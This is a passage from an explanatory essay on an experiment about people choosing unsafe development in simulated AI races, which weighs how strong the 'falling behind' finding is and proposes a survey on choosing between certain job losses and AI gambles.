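Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, and that their risk preferences, measured with a separate task, would help explain who chose unsafe development. But players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and those who were cautious in the separate task weren't noticeably more cautious in the race.

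The opponent's behavior mattered more. In the fullest analysis, which covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. People who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

#### How strong is the evidence on falling behind?

The finding in the paper's title is less secure. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it only after their original predictions had failed. If both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development. But this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those ahead more likely to make another. Falling behind therefore seems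 to tempt people who have been playing safe, but it doesn't explain unsafe choices in general.

Even where the effect appears, players may be trying to earn more rather than acting out of fear. A player who is far behind and keeps playing safe will probably lose. Unsafe development gives that player a chance to catch up, and the setback can happen only if they catch up. If a setback leaves them no worse off than losing the race would, they have little to lose, and anyone who wants to earn more should take the chance. The leader is already likely to win and so has more to lose from the same move. This would also help explain why measured risk preferences made so little difference.

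By contrast, the players at the start of the race don't face any of the three forms. Developing safely doesn't guarantee that a player will win or lose, because the result depends on the opponent.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. When the maximum risk was 10 percent, always choosing unsafe development did best. At 60 and 90 percent, the best strategies responded to the opponent's previous choice, after opening with an unsafe choice at 60 percent and a safe one at 90 percent. These results hold when success strongly determines which strategies spread. The version of the simulation that best fitted the experiment included much more random behavior, so it is weaker evidence that the players had worked out good strategies.

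The game leaves out the main danger in the AI debate, which is that a catastrophe could kill the loser of the race along with the winner. In the game, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. The leaders of a company falling behind in a real race may feel it has nothing to lose, even though its employees and customers have something to lose. The experiment suggests that such a company could act recklessly even if nobody there likes risk, so knowing that citizens or engineers are cautious wouldn't be enough to predict what their country or company will do.

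### A question that would test the idea

None of these AI experiments asks people to choose between a sure loss and an AI gamble with stated odds, but Baekgaard's police question would be easy to adapt. Suppose an industry employs 60,000 people and the government must choose between two policies. One bans the industry from using a new AI system, and a known number of jobs are lost as foreign competitors take its customers. The other allows the system, which could save every job or destroy them all. Changing the numbers produces all three forms of the choice.

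| Form | If AI is forbidden | If AI is allowed | Prospect theory predicts | A taste for certainty, whatever the outcome, predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-average choice | 40,000 lose their jobs | 2/3 chance that 60,000 lose their jobs, 1/3 chance that nobody does | Allow | Forbid |
| Nothing-to-lose choice | 60,000 lose their jobs | 2/3 chance that 60,000 lose their jobs, 1/3 chance that nobody does | Allow | Forbid |
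| Small-chance choice | 60 lose their jobs | 1 in 1,000 chance that 60,000 lose their jobs, otherwise nobody does | Forbid | Forbid |

Both ideas predict that people will forbid the AI system in the small-chance choice, so that choice can't distinguish between them. Their predictions differ in the equal-average choice, but someone who forbids the system there might only want to protect the 20,000 remaining jobs. In the nothing-to-lose choice there are no jobs left to protect, so a majority for forbidding the system would be evidence that people prefer certain ruin to an uncertain escape.

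The options would need careful wording, since incomplete descriptions seem to have produced much of the framing effect in the disease problem. Each option should include both how many people keep their jobs and how many lose them, with a note that the numbers are exact. It would also help to describe the odds as three equally likely cases, two bad and one good, so that nobody imagines an outcome worse than the ones listed.

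Some people will choose certain ruin by accident. The researchers could estimate how many by asking another group to choose between losing 40,000 jobs for certain and losing 60,000 for certain. If 8 percent of that group chose the larger loss, then finding that 8 percent chose certain ruin over the gamble would not be evidence of a preference for certainty.

People may also forbid the system because they dislike AI rather than gambles. A third group could read the same question, with the same jobs at stake and the same odds, about a new machine that doesn't use AI. If people forbid the AI system much more often, uncertainty can't explain the difference. The researchers should also ask whether participants believed the stated odds, because someone who thinks AI is sure to destroy every job doesn't believe the gamble could save any.

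Another version could test ambiguity by saying that experts disagree and put the chance of losing all the jobs anywhere between 1/2 and 5/6. A pessimist would have good reason to accept the sure loss in the equal-average choice, but not in the nothing-to-lose choice, where the system still has at least a 1/6 chance of saving every job.

Jobs are a better starting point than extinction because people can picture a factory closing and are more likely to believe that a government could know roughly how many workers it would affect. Researchers could then replace the lost jobs with deaths, and finally with the end of humanity, to see whether answers change as the stakes rise. For extinction, they would have to specify whether people who give up AI can expect to live out their lives as usual, so that all participants start from the same reference point.
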